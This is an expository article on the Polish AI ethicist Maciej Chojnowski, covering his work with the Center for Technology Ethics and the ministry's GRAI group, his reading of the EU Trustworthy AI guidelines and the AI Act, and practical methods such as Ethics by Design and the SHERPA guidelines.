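# Maciej Chojnowski on AI ethics and governance in Poland

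## Chojnowski's career, his writing and the Center for Technology Ethics

Maciej Chojnowski is a Polish editor and writer on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He co-founded the Center for Technology Ethics (Centrum Etyki Technologii, CET), a unit of the Humanites Institute in Warsaw, and directs its programme. He also belongs to an expert group at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs and to the national committee that works on technical standards for AI. Much of his work concerns how organisations that build or use AI can put into practice the ethical principles they have formally adopted.

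*Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji* (2023), a paper from a state-funded Polish research project, put the number of AI ethics codes and sets of standards at more than 200. Two EU documents matter most for understanding Chojnowski's work. The first is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU Guidelines), which the European Commission's high-level expert group published in April 2019. They are voluntary and define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The second is the AI Act, a binding regulation of June 2024 that sets duties according to the risk a system poses. Providers of high-risk systems must, for example, keep detailed documentation and make human oversight possible. The European Commission also lists disclosure duties, so that people who use a chatbot know they are dealing with a machine.

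### From supercomputing to a portal on AI

Chojnowski popularised science before he moved into AI ethics. His first relevant job was at ICM, the University of Warsaw's supercomputing centre, where he promoted high-performance computing, the use of very powerful computers for calculations that ordinary ones cannot handle. There he also co-created Otwarta Nauka ("Open Science"), a website that advocated open access to data and research. These details come from his biographical note in GRAI's *Jak używać sztucznej inteligencji zgodnie z wytycznymi Komisji Europejskiej w zakresie etyki?* (2025), a collection he edited and partly wrote on using AI in line with the EU Guidelines.

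He went on to edit sztucznainteligencja.org.pl ("artificial intelligence" in Polish), a non-commercial portal where he covered the ethics and law of AI. OPI PIB, a state research institute for information processing in Warsaw, launched the site with support from the Ministry of Science and Higher Education. At the launch, polishscience.pl described it as the first Polish website devoted entirely to AI, automation and robotics. The site was meant to combine news with education, presenting research from Poland and abroad, national AI strategies, and profiles of the people behind new ideas.

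The portal also discussed who should do AI ethics. "Czy grozi nam odwrót od etyki SI?" ("Are we facing a retreat from AI ethics?") described how technology companies had written their own codes, appointed boards of ethics specialists and, in some cases, paid for research. Commentators noticed that large companies were co-funding research centres and doubted that the research would stay neutral. According to the article, people gradually came to associate ethical AI with image-building and lobbying. Critics used the term "ethics washing" for the use of ethics to make a company's conduct look better than it is. The article concluded that reflection on the ethics of AI cannot be left to companies alone, because if the public equates AI ethics with corporate self-regulation, it will stop trusting the whole field of research.

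*Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji* quotes this article at some length but names no author, so the argument can be attributed only to the portal, not to Chojnowski. The same footnote cites two other pieces on the site, one about the failure of Google's ethics board and one about Facebook's support for European research on ethical AI. The portal, whose publisher did not depend on corporate money, evidently wrote about corporate funding of ethics repeatedly.

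Chojnowski has expressed a related but different view under his own name. In *Etyka technologii w programie kształcenia akademickiego doby AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture on technology ethics in university teaching, he lists self-regulation alongside regulation from above as one of the forms that rules for AI can take. He also warns there that codes by themselves lead to superficiality and formalism. This criticism applies to codes regardless of who writes them, whereas the portal article was about who writes them and who pays.

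He also wrote *Etyka sztucznej inteligencji. Wprowadzenie* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction"). His biography in the GRAI report calls it the first popular-science synthesis in Polish on the responsible development of AI. Because Chojnowski edited the report, this is more a description of the book's place in the market than an independent judgement of its quality.

### The Humanites Institute and the CET

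The CET is housed in an institute that works on the relation between people and technology. The institute's full name in 2026 is Instytut Humanites – Człowiek i Technologia ("Human and Technology"). *Człowiek vs. algorytmy i sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), a December issue of Pomorski Thinkletter on people and algorithms, listed Zofia Dzik as the institute's president and included her essay on humanising the technological revolution. *Nie chcę rozmawiać z botem. Czy jeszcze mam wybór?* (Konkel, 2026), a newspaper report from December, gives the president's name as Zofia Wilk.

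Within the institute, the CET has developed its own approach to AI governance, which sorts the work and the people responsible for it along four dimensions. Chojnowski presented it in his October 2024 lecture at an academic forum on the quality of higher education.

Robert Sroka, a member of the CET's council, is a partner at the investment fund Abris Capital and teaches business ethics at Kozminski University. He has advised supervisory and management boards on ethics programmes in several dozen projects. His opening chapter in the GRAI report gives some idea of the thinking around the CET, though the views are his and not Chojnowski's. Sroka argues that "AI ethics" means the ethics of human beings towards AI, since people still set the terms on which algorithms run and can switch them off. He therefore blames failures on developers, scientists and users who cite competitiveness or the laws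 of capitalism as excuses. His remedy draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who defined ethics as aiming at a good life with and for others in just institutions. Sroka concludes from this that institutions have to work well enough to put values into effect, and that people need an ethical education because general principles do not settle particular cases in which duties conflict.

In its most recent public initiative, the institute held a conference in Warsaw on 3 December 2026 and presented a ten-point charter of human rights in the age of AI. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *Charter of Human Rights in the age of AI* (2026), the institute wants people who refuse AI to be able to get services, an education and a job all the same. It objects to systems built to make users emotionally dependent, to take the place of human relationships or to hide the difference between a person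 and a machine. It also wants extra safeguards for vulnerable people, and democratic control over when unsafe AI is shut down or taken out of use.

At the conference, Jan Szuster showed why a right to refuse needs the words about exclusion. He is an engineer who created Totupoint, a system that helps blind people find their way in public places. The example in Konkel's report is a caller who declines to talk to a bot and is put 42nd in the queue for a human consultant, which leaves the caller almost no choice in practice. Szuster was also worried that more and more official business requires the internet, and that people debating how to make technology accessible to everyone seldom mention a right to do without it.

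In a message read out at the event, Piotr Sankowski, director of the Polish AI research institute IDEAS, argued that Europe needs technical control over AI systems if it is to enforce human rights, according to Warsaw Business Journal's summary. Sroka's assurance that people can still switch the algorithms off does not specify who can do so. If Sankowski is right, democratic oversight of a shutdown would achieve little when the means of shutting a system down are outside Europe, and no charter can provide those means.

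The charter is evidence of what the institute stands for. It should not be read as a statement of Chojnowski's own position.

### The ministry's expert group and the standards committee

Chojnowski does most of his work for public bodies through GRAI, the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence at the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji). Its members come from universities and business and work without pay. They organise themselves in thematic sections and take on projects. The ministry announced a list of these projects in October 2023. In the first half of 2025, the ministry's news page recorded several results of the group's work, including an article on the dangers of careless use of generative AI, an expert opinion on the interoperability of public systems, members' comments on Article 5 of the AI Act (which bans certain practices) and a conference on AI in education,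 administration, business and law. One section produces a newsletter on international cooperation, and an issue published during Poland's presidency of the Council of the EU had a record ten texts by people connected with that section.

Chojnowski's own project in GRAI is on practical AI ethics. It uses Ethics by Design, a method from the EU research project SIENNA for building ethical requirements into an AI system from the start. He also chaired the work on the GRAI report, which experts from the subgroup on ethics and law prepared and Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji released on 31 January 2025.

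Chojnowski and Sroka wrote the report with Ewelina Bogiel, Iwona Karkliniewska, Alicja Kaszuba and Marzena Tyl. Bogiel, Kaszuba and Tyl are lawyers who specialise in compliance, which means making sure that an organisation follows the rules that apply to it. Bogiel runs a compliance department at a financial institution, and Tyl is chief compliance officer at the National Centre for Research and Development, a state funding agency. Karkliniewska works on innovation policy and led an international team that assessed countries' AI policies. The group has more experience of running procedures in organisations than of academic philosophy, and the report's contents reflect this. It starts with fundamental rights and the criticism of ethics codes, then spends much of its length on tools and methods, and closes with recommendations for central government.

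In his preface, Chojnowski is modest about what the collection can do. He advises readers to keep the source documents within reach, above all the EU Guidelines and the materials from SIENNA and from SHERPA, another EU research project, because he and his colleagues wanted to help people use those documents, not replace them. He also explains two deliberate omissions. The AI Act is not a main subject because the group chose to concentrate on the ethical side of trustworthy AI, so a company cannot use the collection to check whether it complies with the law. Technical standards are not a main subject either, because copyright protects their text and Chojnowski thought that any discussion under that constraint would be superficial.

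Chojnowski sits on Technical Committee 338 for artificial intelligence at PKN, the Polish standards body, so lack of access to the field does not explain the second omission. The committee leads Poland's cooperation with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes international AI standards, and with its European counterpart, CEN/CLC/JTC 21. These standards turn broad requirements into specifications that an organisation can check itself against. He tries to do something similar for ethics by other means.

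The GRAI report is not government policy, although the ministry helped to organise the work and a government IT centre handled the layout and proofreading. A notice at the front states that the experts alone are responsible for the contents and that their opinions should not be read as the official position of the Council of Ministers or any of its members. The recommendations to central government are therefore advice from unpaid outsiders, which ministers are free to ignore. The six authors are also not responsible for one another's chapters. Sroka's view that ethics limits nothing except suffering and does not hold back economic growth is his own, and not necessarily that of Chojnowski as editor.

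## What he takes trustworthy AI to require, and how he relates it to the EU AI Act

Chojnowski gives his own reading of trustworthy AI in one chapter of the GRAI report. He treats it as a normative model of how Europe ought to build and use AI. It aims to let citizens use the technology without fearing that it will systematically wrong them. Most of the chapter explains the EU Guidelines sympathetically, and nearly all of his disagreements with them are in the footnotes.

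### From human dignity to seven requirements

To count as trustworthy under the EU definition, an AI system must be lawful, ethical and robust. The expert group left law out of the Guidelines because legislators deal with it elsewhere, now chiefly in the AI Act. Robustness means that the technology is secure and suits the social setting in which people use it. For Chojnowski, ethics covers questions that the legal distinction between permitted and forbidden cannot settle, such as which direction technology should take or what to do when two values conflict.

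The model starts from fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Five groups of rights matter most: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. Dignity is what they have in common. Chojnowski uses these rights to show how closely law and ethics are connected. People can enforce them in court, but the rights also express a moral status that human beings have regardless of what courts decide.

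The expert group derived four principles from the rights. Respect for autonomy means that people who deal with an AI system can still decide for themselves and take part in democratic life. Prevention of harm covers people, other living things and the environment, and calls for extra care where AI would give one side far more control or information than the other. Fairness requires a just division of benefits and burdens, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. Explicability requires openness about what a system does and why. A system in health care or social welfare needs fuller explanations than one that recommends products to shoppers.

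These principles are still abstract, and the expert group developed them into seven requirements. Chojnowski matches each one to at least one principle.

| Requirement | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm |
| Transparency | Explicability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
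| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm |
| Accountability | Fairness |

The requirement of human agency and oversight begins with an assessment of how a system could affect fundamental rights and a way for people to report violations. Users also need enough information to understand the system and challenge its results. Oversight can take several forms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the design cycle and then monitor how the system runs. With a human in command, people supervise the system's overall operation and decide when and how to use it. In a bank, for instance, a loan officer who confirms every refusal is in the loop, while a director who can withdraw the scoring model is in command.

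Accountability supplements the other six requirements. Organisations must make internal or external audits possible, depending on where they use a system and how it affects fundamental rights. They must let people report wrong or harmful decisions, and they must assess a system's impact during design, deployment and use. People whom the system treats unfairly need a way to obtain redress. When requirements conflict, those in charge should use ethical assessment to look for a compromise that violates no fundamental right. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, they should stop developing or using the system in that form. This is probably the hardest demand in the Guidelines for an organisation to impose on itself, since it can mean abandoning a finished product.

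Chojnowski stresses that an organisation never finishes this work. A system that met the requirements at launch may need changes later, so its developers and operators have to plan for repeated assessment. He also considers the requirements too abstract to guide design as they stand.

### When principles conflict: the case of crime prediction

The expert group acknowledged that its principles can conflict, and Chojnowski repeats its example of AI that predicts crimes. Preventing harm justifies acting before a crime takes place, but the surveillance involved conflicts with autonomy and privacy. Chojnowski asks people to avoid arbitrary choices and follow the rules of ethical reasoning, but he does not rank the principles. He adds that sometimes no compromise is possible, for example when it would sacrifice human dignity.

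This gives little guidance to anyone who has to decide, since two conscientious officials could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. EU law has since removed part of the choice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction among nine prohibited practices. That ban took effect on 2 February 2025, two days after the ministry released the GRAI report, and Chojnowski does not mention it when he discusses the example.

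The Commission's short label covers predictions about individuals. It does not obviously cover a system that forecasts which streets will see burglaries, though that system may depend on just as much surveillance. In such cases, someone still has to do the weighing that Chojnowski describes.

### The faults he finds in the EU Guidelines

The crime example also leads Chojnowski to his most important criticism, which is that the Guidelines don't make clear whether the four principles only forbid abuses or also call for beneficial uses of AI. The expert group's descriptions of the principles suggest that they only forbid abuses, but its crime example suggests otherwise, because crime prediction can count as a way of honouring the principle only if the principle calls for actively preventing harm.

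If the principle means only that an AI system must not hurt anyone, the crime example contains no real dilemma, since surveillance infringes autonomy and none of the principles supports it. If it also supports using AI to prevent harm, every agency with a worthy purpose has an ethical argument for its system, and autonomy becomes one consideration among several. The second reading fits the Commission's wider aims better. Chojnowski notes at the end of his chapter that the Commission wants trustworthy AI to drive innovation that is good for people and the environment as well as to remove dangers. An organisation that adopts the Guidelines would do well to choose a reading before it weighs the principles against each other.

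In another footnote, Chojnowski notes that the expert group calls the four principles "ethical" but also calls them the foundations of trustworthy AI. If they support the whole concept of trustworthy AI, they cannot belong to its ethical component alone. Chojnowski prefers this broader interpretation, although he grants that the expert group may have ignored the legal component here because the Guidelines do not cover law. The label makes very little difference to an engineer, because the seven requirements are the same either way. It could matter more to a compliance department, where lawyers who classify the principles as ethics may treat them as optional. On Chojnowski's reading, the principles also affect how the organisation understands its legal duties.

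He has a similar complaint about robustness, which is both one of the three components and the second requirement, listed under ethics. He calls this a confusion of levels that makes the Guidelines harder to follow and open to the charge of redundancy. The consequences may be slightly worse than he suggests, because robustness as a component includes a system's fit with its social setting, while the second requirement is mostly technical. It covers resistance to attack, emergency plans, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. A team could meet that requirement and conclude that its system was robust without asking whether it suited the people it would affect. The team should notice the omission if it takes the sixth requirement, on societal well-being, seriously.

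### Nemitz's objection to trusting AI

Paul Nemitz of the European Commission raised a more basic objection at a CET conference in June 2022. By Chojnowski's account, Nemitz insisted that people must stay critical of every form of power, including power exercised through technology, and should be especially cautious about the idea of trusting AI. Chojnowski has some sympathy with this view. He calls the demand for trust in AI rather idealistic and mentions that other experts, some with ties to EU institutions, also had reservations.

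He replies that readers should look at the context the concept came from, its parts and how they fit together, rather than dwell on the word. This partly answers Nemitz. When an organisation provides audits, human oversight, the ability to contest a decision and the right to redress, citizens who do not trust a system have a way to act on their suspicions. A system can also deserve trust without anyone having to trust it blindly.

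The reply is weaker, however, when the word is used to address the public. Chojnowski quotes with approval a European Commission communication of April 2019 that presents trustworthy AI as a distinctive brand for Europe and its industry. The Commission now says on its website that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Most visitors will never read the seven requirements behind the word, so they see only the kind of official assurance that people who follow Nemitz's advice should question.

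### What the AI Act leaves to ethics

Chojnowski regards the Guidelines and the AI Act as complementary. Many of their requirements coincide, and in the Act's preamble the legislators list all seven requirements from the Guidelines and encourage people to follow them. They call the requirements "ethical principles", a slip that he thinks could mislead but does no real harm, because they also describe each one. He takes the reference to the Guidelines as proof that the Commission's 2019 vision is still current. A commenter on Poland's draft AI law, discussing discrimination, also noted that the Act refers to the Guidelines. The comment appears in a consultation table on the website of PIIT (2025), a Polish IT industry chamber.

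The reference in the preamble is weaker evidence than Chojnowski suggests. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU regulation but creates no duties of its own, so a company can ignore the encouragement without breaking the law.

His main concern is the serious risk that organisations, now that they have a statute to satisfy, will aim for purely formal compliance and lose sight of the wider purpose. In 2019 the expert group had similarly cautioned against mechanically ticking items off a checklist and asked for ethical reasoning suited to each context.

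Sceptics have the opposite worry, that voluntary ethics achieves little without enforceable law. Some of Chojnowski's co-authors in the GRAI report support them. Bogiel points out that a programmer, unlike a doctor, does not risk losing their profession for breaking an ethics code, and she warns that in the worst case companies will use principles to manipulate their image. Sroka thinks people can be calm about a future with AI if society enforces fundamental rights with iron discipline, but adds that so far it is failing to. In the explanatory memorandum to its AI bill, the Polish government also judged the alternatives to a statute insufficient. But it was deciding how to apply an EU regulation in Poland, so this is only indirect evidence about ethics codes.

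The sceptics are right about enforcement, and Chojnowski gives no sign of disagreeing. By his definition, AI that breaks the law cannot be trustworthy, so he never offers ethics as a substitute for law. But he disagrees with anyone who thinks that law is enough. The scope of the Act supports his view. It leaves systems with minimal or no risk unregulated, and the Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A shop that uses AI to recommend products may therefore have few or no duties under the Act, but the questions in the Guidelines about fairness and explanation still apply to it.

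He gives less evidence for his fear of box-ticking, and he names no company in which compliance work has displaced ethical thinking. The rules for high-risk systems, which are the most likely to have that effect, do not yet apply, so nobody can test his prediction properly before the end of 2027.

Chojnowski's known views on the Act come from this chapter. He had no part in an earlier legal study, *Analiza związku Aktu w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji z wybranymi obowiązującymi i projektowanymi* (2023), by the ethics and law subgroup of GRAI (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji). Its twenty authors, led by the lawyer Roman Bieda, include Kaszuba. The study compared the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act with other legislation and found, for example, that the drafters said they did not intend to create new grounds for processing personal data but then created some in two articles. Chojnowski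 does not take up legal problems of this kind. He has also made no known comment on the EU's 2026 amendments or Poland's implementing law, both of which came after his chapter.

### The law in December 2026

The EU amended the Act, including its timetable, in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May to deal with problems such as missing standards and slow preparation in the member states. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts the Parliament's adoption in June.

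| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August 2026 |
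| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Late standards are one reason for the delay. A provider whose high-risk system conforms to an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duties in the Act. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. Chojnowski complains that the Guidelines are too abstract to apply directly, and the Act has a similar problem, because specialists still have to work out what an organisation should check to meet its binding requirements.

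Philip Haynes, a public policy researcher, explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the amendments postpone some duties, simplify others for smaller organisations and extend the bans. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only bought time. She believes the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. Chojnowski worries that organisations will do no more than the Act requires. His complaint is compatible with hers, since a company that spends most of its budget on paperwork will have little left for ethical reflection.

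President Karol Nawrocki had signed Poland's law implementing the Act by late July, as Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) reported, and most of it took effect on 11 August. The law created a supervisory body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI). The Ministry of Digital Affairs handles the commission's administration, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). The law also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out systems under supervision, and lets people complain about breaches of the AI rules.

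Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported that the Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska to chair Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI) on 18 September. She is a computer scientist who previously headed the ministry's Department of Research and Innovation, whose staff gave organisational support to the GRAI report. At her Senate hearing, civil society representatives asked about the regulator's independence. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) also reports that she plans to begin inspections with systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs. The first complaints were arriving by the end of September, and Krzypkowska told the newspaper in *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) that people stand behind AI's black boxes and cannot shift responsibility onto the technology. KRiBSI has since announced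 on its website its first meeting, online services and recruitment for an advisory Social Council.

The complaints procedure puts part of the accountability requirement into practice by giving people somewhere to report a harmful system, but it covers only breaches of the rules. Someone who thinks a lawful system is unfair, or should never have been built, has to raise this with the organisation that runs it.

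Poland's national AI policy is a separate document from the law. In 2023 the GRAI subgroup on ethics and law listed helping to evaluate and further develop the policy as one of its tasks. It is uncertain how far that work had progressed by December 2026.

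## How organisations and public offices can put the requirements into practice

Much of the GRAI report is about putting the seven requirements of the EU Guidelines into practice by turning an abstract word such as "fairness" into a task that a named person carries out at a given stage of a project. The contributors recommend one method for teams that build AI and another for organisations that use it.

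### Why principles are not enough

Ewelina Bogiel explains the problem in a chapter on principlism, an approach to ethics that starts from a short list of general principles. She relies on *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine because the principles in AI codes closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. He concluded that AI lacks four things that make principles work for doctors.

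Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas developers in a private company owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has professional norms that doctors have revised over centuries, sometimes after atrocities, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents that help staff apply principles to particular cases, but AI has no proven methods for doing this. Programmers are also less accountable than doctors because they do not risk losing their profession.

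The lack of methods matters because "fairness" and "dignity" have several defensible meanings, so two teams can sign the same code and build systems that treat people quite differently. According to Mittelstadt, agreement on a principle does not justify the detailed rules that people derive from it, so someone has to defend each step from principle to rule. He cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis, which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

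Bogiel concludes that principlism is an important step but needs practical additions, and she refers readers to Ethics by Design. Ethics by Design addresses only the lack of methods. Mittelstadt had doubts about such methods because researchers had mostly studied them in universities, and he expected companies to drop ethical considerations that conflicted with commercial incentives. His proposals include independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI. The AI Act has since added legal accountability for some systems, but it cannot give developers a common aim or a professional tradition.

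Another contributor to the GRAI report, Alicja Kaszuba, is more positive about codes, partly because they tell customers what values a company follows. The meta-analysis, though, gives customers little reason to rely on a code that nobody enforces.

### What the available tools cover

An organisation that wants something more practical than a code has many options. Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman reviewed them in *Putting AI ethics to work*, a 2021 paper that Marzena Tyl summarises in the GRAI report. Between May 2019 and December 2020 they collected 169 English-language documents on AI ethics and kept the 39 that offered a practical tool for applying principles.

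For each of the 39 tools, the researchers recorded who would use it, what technique it involved, which stage of a system's life it applied to and whether anyone outside the organisation took part. They compared the results with older practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial auditing. Members of the public take part in environmental assessments, and financial auditors work independently of the managers whose accounts they examine.

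By these standards the AI tools did poorly. Tyl reports that none of them rested on a specific law, so organisations were regulating themselves voluntarily, without the outside verification that is normal in other fields. The tools were mainly for people who produce AI systems and for senior decision-makers, and they did little to involve others a system might affect. The difficulty of choosing a tool was itself a barrier for developers and buyers. The finding about law is now partly out of date because Ayling and Chapman finished collecting documents before the AI Act existed.

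Other researchers have criticised what the tools leave out. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that the tools lack guidance on power within organisations, for example on what an employee can do when a manager wants to release a system despite an ethical objection. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* argues that most toolkits oversimplify ethics and that this limits the change they can bring about. Because these criticisms concern the tools' contents, they are weaker evidence about effects than a comparison between organisations that use the tools and those that do not.

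### Ethics by Design, for teams that build AI

Anna Kowalska explains Ethics by Design in the GRAI report, although she is not in its list of authors. Developers using this method treat ethical requirements the same way as reliability or security. Kowalska advises starting early in a project because that is when teams choose the data and the modelling technique, which are the source of many ethical problems.

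The method has five levels, which run from abstract to concrete:

- **Values.** There are six: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, accountability and oversight, and transparency. Technical robustness is missing from the list, presumably because engineers already treat it as an ordinary requirement.
- **Conditions.** These describe what a system must be like to respect a value. A fair system must avoid discrimination in its data and algorithms and be accessible to people with different abilities. Its developers must also assess its possible social impact.
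- **Guidelines.** These are tasks for the development team, such as testing data for bias and correcting it before use.
- **Methodologies.** The team fits the tasks to its own way of working, which may involve repeated short cycles instead of one long sequence.
- **Tools and methods.** The team chooses specific techniques for carrying out the tasks.

Kowalska assigns the tasks to six stages of design. For fairness they are as follows.

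| Design stage | What the team does about fairness |
|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Considers whether unfairness could cause serious social harm, reduce people's control over their lives, or lead to discrimination or stigma |
| Specifying requirements | Has no separate fairness task, but checks that the specification includes the relevant ethical requirements |
| High-level design | Checks whether some users would get better functions than others, then justifies the difference or changes the design; assesses accessibility |
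| Collecting and preparing data | Checks how the training data represent social groups, looks for hidden stereotypes and corrects harmful bias |
| Detailed design and building | Keeps checking for algorithmic bias and tests the interface with different groups |
| Testing and evaluation | Has no separate fairness task, but makes sure that employees and outsiders can report bias |

The gap at the testing stage is a weakness because a system trained on representative data can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and final testing is an obvious time to measure this. Kowalska presents her lists as a proposal for a general AI system, so a team can add the test. Without it, the team would have to rely on its earlier checks and on other people's complaints to find such differences.

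During high-level design, the team also decides who will oversee the project's ethics, which could be an independent consultant or a company ethics board. Kowalska wants the team to settle what powers the overseer has and what happens if the overseer disagrees with developers or clients. These questions address the problem of power that *Seeing Like a Toolkit* raised, but the method lets the company answer them, and it could limit its ethics board to giving advice.

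Kowalska acknowledges that adapting the method to a particular project still requires ethicists to work closely with data engineers, system architects and others. Many teams have no ethicist, and to help them she suggests separate guidance for systems that process images, text and tables, with examples of suitable tools.

### The SHERPA guidelines, for organisations that use AI

Chojnowski's own chapter on methods is about organisations that use AI. An office that buys a finished system has little control over how the supplier trained it, but can decide which system to buy, how staff use it and when to stop using it. Chojnowski suggests the name "Ethically aligned Implementation" for this kind of work and analyses a set of guidelines from the SHERPA project.

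Brey, Lundgren and colleagues based their 2020 *Guidelines for the Ethical Use of AI and Big Data Systems* on the seven EU requirements, which they adjusted slightly, and on 25 earlier sets of guidelines. They divided each requirement into sub-requirements. Transparency, for example, consists of traceability, explainability and communication.

They also divided the work between the board, which is responsible for IT strategy, and executive managers, who are responsible for five stages of IT management: planning, buying or designing a system, putting it into service, running it, and monitoring and improving it. The stages come from COBIT and ITIL, two widely used frameworks for managing IT, so many IT departments will already know them.

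The result is 72 numbered requirements, which Chojnowski calls "final". Number 1 is for the board, and numbers 2 to 9 give general instructions for the five management stages. Numbers 10 to 72 are operational, meaning they apply the sub-requirements to the work done at particular stages. Chojnowski gives the correct total but evidently miscounts the operational requirements, writing 62 instead of 63.

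Chojnowski criticises the guidelines for using "requirement" for three different things, though he thinks this makes them harder to follow but no less useful. The confusion could still cause mistakes. A manager told to meet "requirement 4" might take it to mean the fourth high-level requirement, which is transparency, or the fourth final requirement, which is to adjust the organisation's IT management to its ethics guidelines.

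Chojnowski thinks that matching requirements to stages takes organisations more work with the SHERPA guidelines than with Ethics by Design. He argues that this may be an advantage, because people who do the matching themselves are more likely to think the process through and adapt it to their needs. The argument is plausible and agrees with Mittelstadt's view that people have to justify each step from principle to practice in its context. But Chojnowski gives no example of an organisation that benefited in this way, and an office with few staff might give up.

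Brey and colleagues have also done more of the matching than his remark suggests, since they name the relevant stages for nearly every operational requirement. The larger remaining task is to assign the work to people. Brey and colleagues acknowledge that the staff who operate a system may not be able to use the guidelines directly, and that organisations still have to train them and give them specific responsibilities.

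### An illustration: ranking applications for benefits

In a hypothetical example, a city office wants to buy a system that ranks benefit applications by urgency so that staff can deal with the neediest households first. The requirements come from Brey and colleagues.

**Buying the system (requirements 5 to 5e).** The office checks the system's purpose against its ethics guidelines and includes ethical criteria in the specification. It compares suppliers, consults applicants and staff, and considers an ethical impact assessment before deciding. The office has the most influence at this stage, because a supplier has less reason to answer difficult questions once it has won the contract.

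**Bias (45a to 49).** Staff find out whose applications the supplier used to train the system. If most came from people who applied online, the system may misjudge older people who use paper forms. The office can ask the supplier to add the missing data, or it can look for another product. Once the system is running, applicants and employees need a way to report bias.

**Explanation (38 to 41).** Before buying a system, the office checks how well people can understand its results. Applicants should be able to get reasons in everyday language. They can't learn the reason for a decision from a score of 0.41, but they can check and challenge a statement that the system recorded no dependent children. Brey and colleagues accept that accuracy may matter more than explanation in health care, but they consider explanation much more important in policing. A benefits office is probably closer to the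 police, because it has to justify how it treats citizens.

**Human oversight (71 and 72).** The office divides tasks between staff and the system, names the person in control and specifies when that person can intervene. It also has to prevent staff from relying too heavily on the ranking. A clerk who decides every application personally but always works from the top of the list still lets the ranking determine who waits. To guard against this, staff could regularly review a random selection of applications from the bottom.

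**Redress (70).** People harmed by the system need a way to have the harm put right, and the office should tell them that it exists. Harm from a ranking system is easy to overlook because nobody receives a refusal, and a family may only notice that its money is late. The office should therefore let people contest their position in the queue as well as the final decision. The text of the guidelines assigns redress only to the stage when a system is put into service, but an overview table also assigns it to everyday operation. The office should follow the table, since most delays will occur after the launch.

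The guidelines do not say how large a difference in error rates between groups would be unacceptable. Several requirements, including the one about asking what data a supplier used for training, apply only "whenever possible". An office could ask, receive no useful answer and still claim to have complied. To avoid this, its managers should decide before the tender which answers would rule a product out.

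### Who is responsible: the CET's four dimensions

A careful project manager at the benefits office could not do all this alone. AI governance covers all the people, institutions, processes and tools involved in managing AI, from international bodies down to individuals. These are the CET's four dimensions of AI governance, as Chojnowski describes them.

| Dimension | What it involves | Who is responsible |
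|---|---|---|
| Institutionalisation | Setting rules, from international and national law to an organisation's own code | Governments, regulators, industry associations, boards and senior managers |
| Operationalisation and contextualisation | Meeting the requirements in particular projects, with methods such as Ethics by Design or ISO standards | AI project managers, programmers, suppliers, boards and all employees who use AI |
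| Integration | Connecting this work with other efforts, such as cybersecurity or the well-being of people and nature | Governments, regulators, industry associations, boards and senior managers |
| Internalisation | Moving from purely formal procedures to a genuine commitment to the declared values | The whole organisation, especially its leaders |

In the benefits office, institutionalisation could mean that the city adopts rules for buying AI. The project manager's check of the training data is an example of operationalisation, and integration would mean including the cybersecurity team in the same review. A clerk who moved an urgent application up the list without fearing a reprimand would be a sign of internalisation.

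Ethics by Design and the SHERPA guidelines mainly serve operationalisation. The research Mittelstadt cites suggests internalisation matters at least as much, since codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. Internalisation is also the hardest of the four dimensions to assign, because when a whole organisation shares a duty, it can easily end up with no one responsible for carrying it out. Chojnowski names no specific method for internalisation in his outline of the dimensions.

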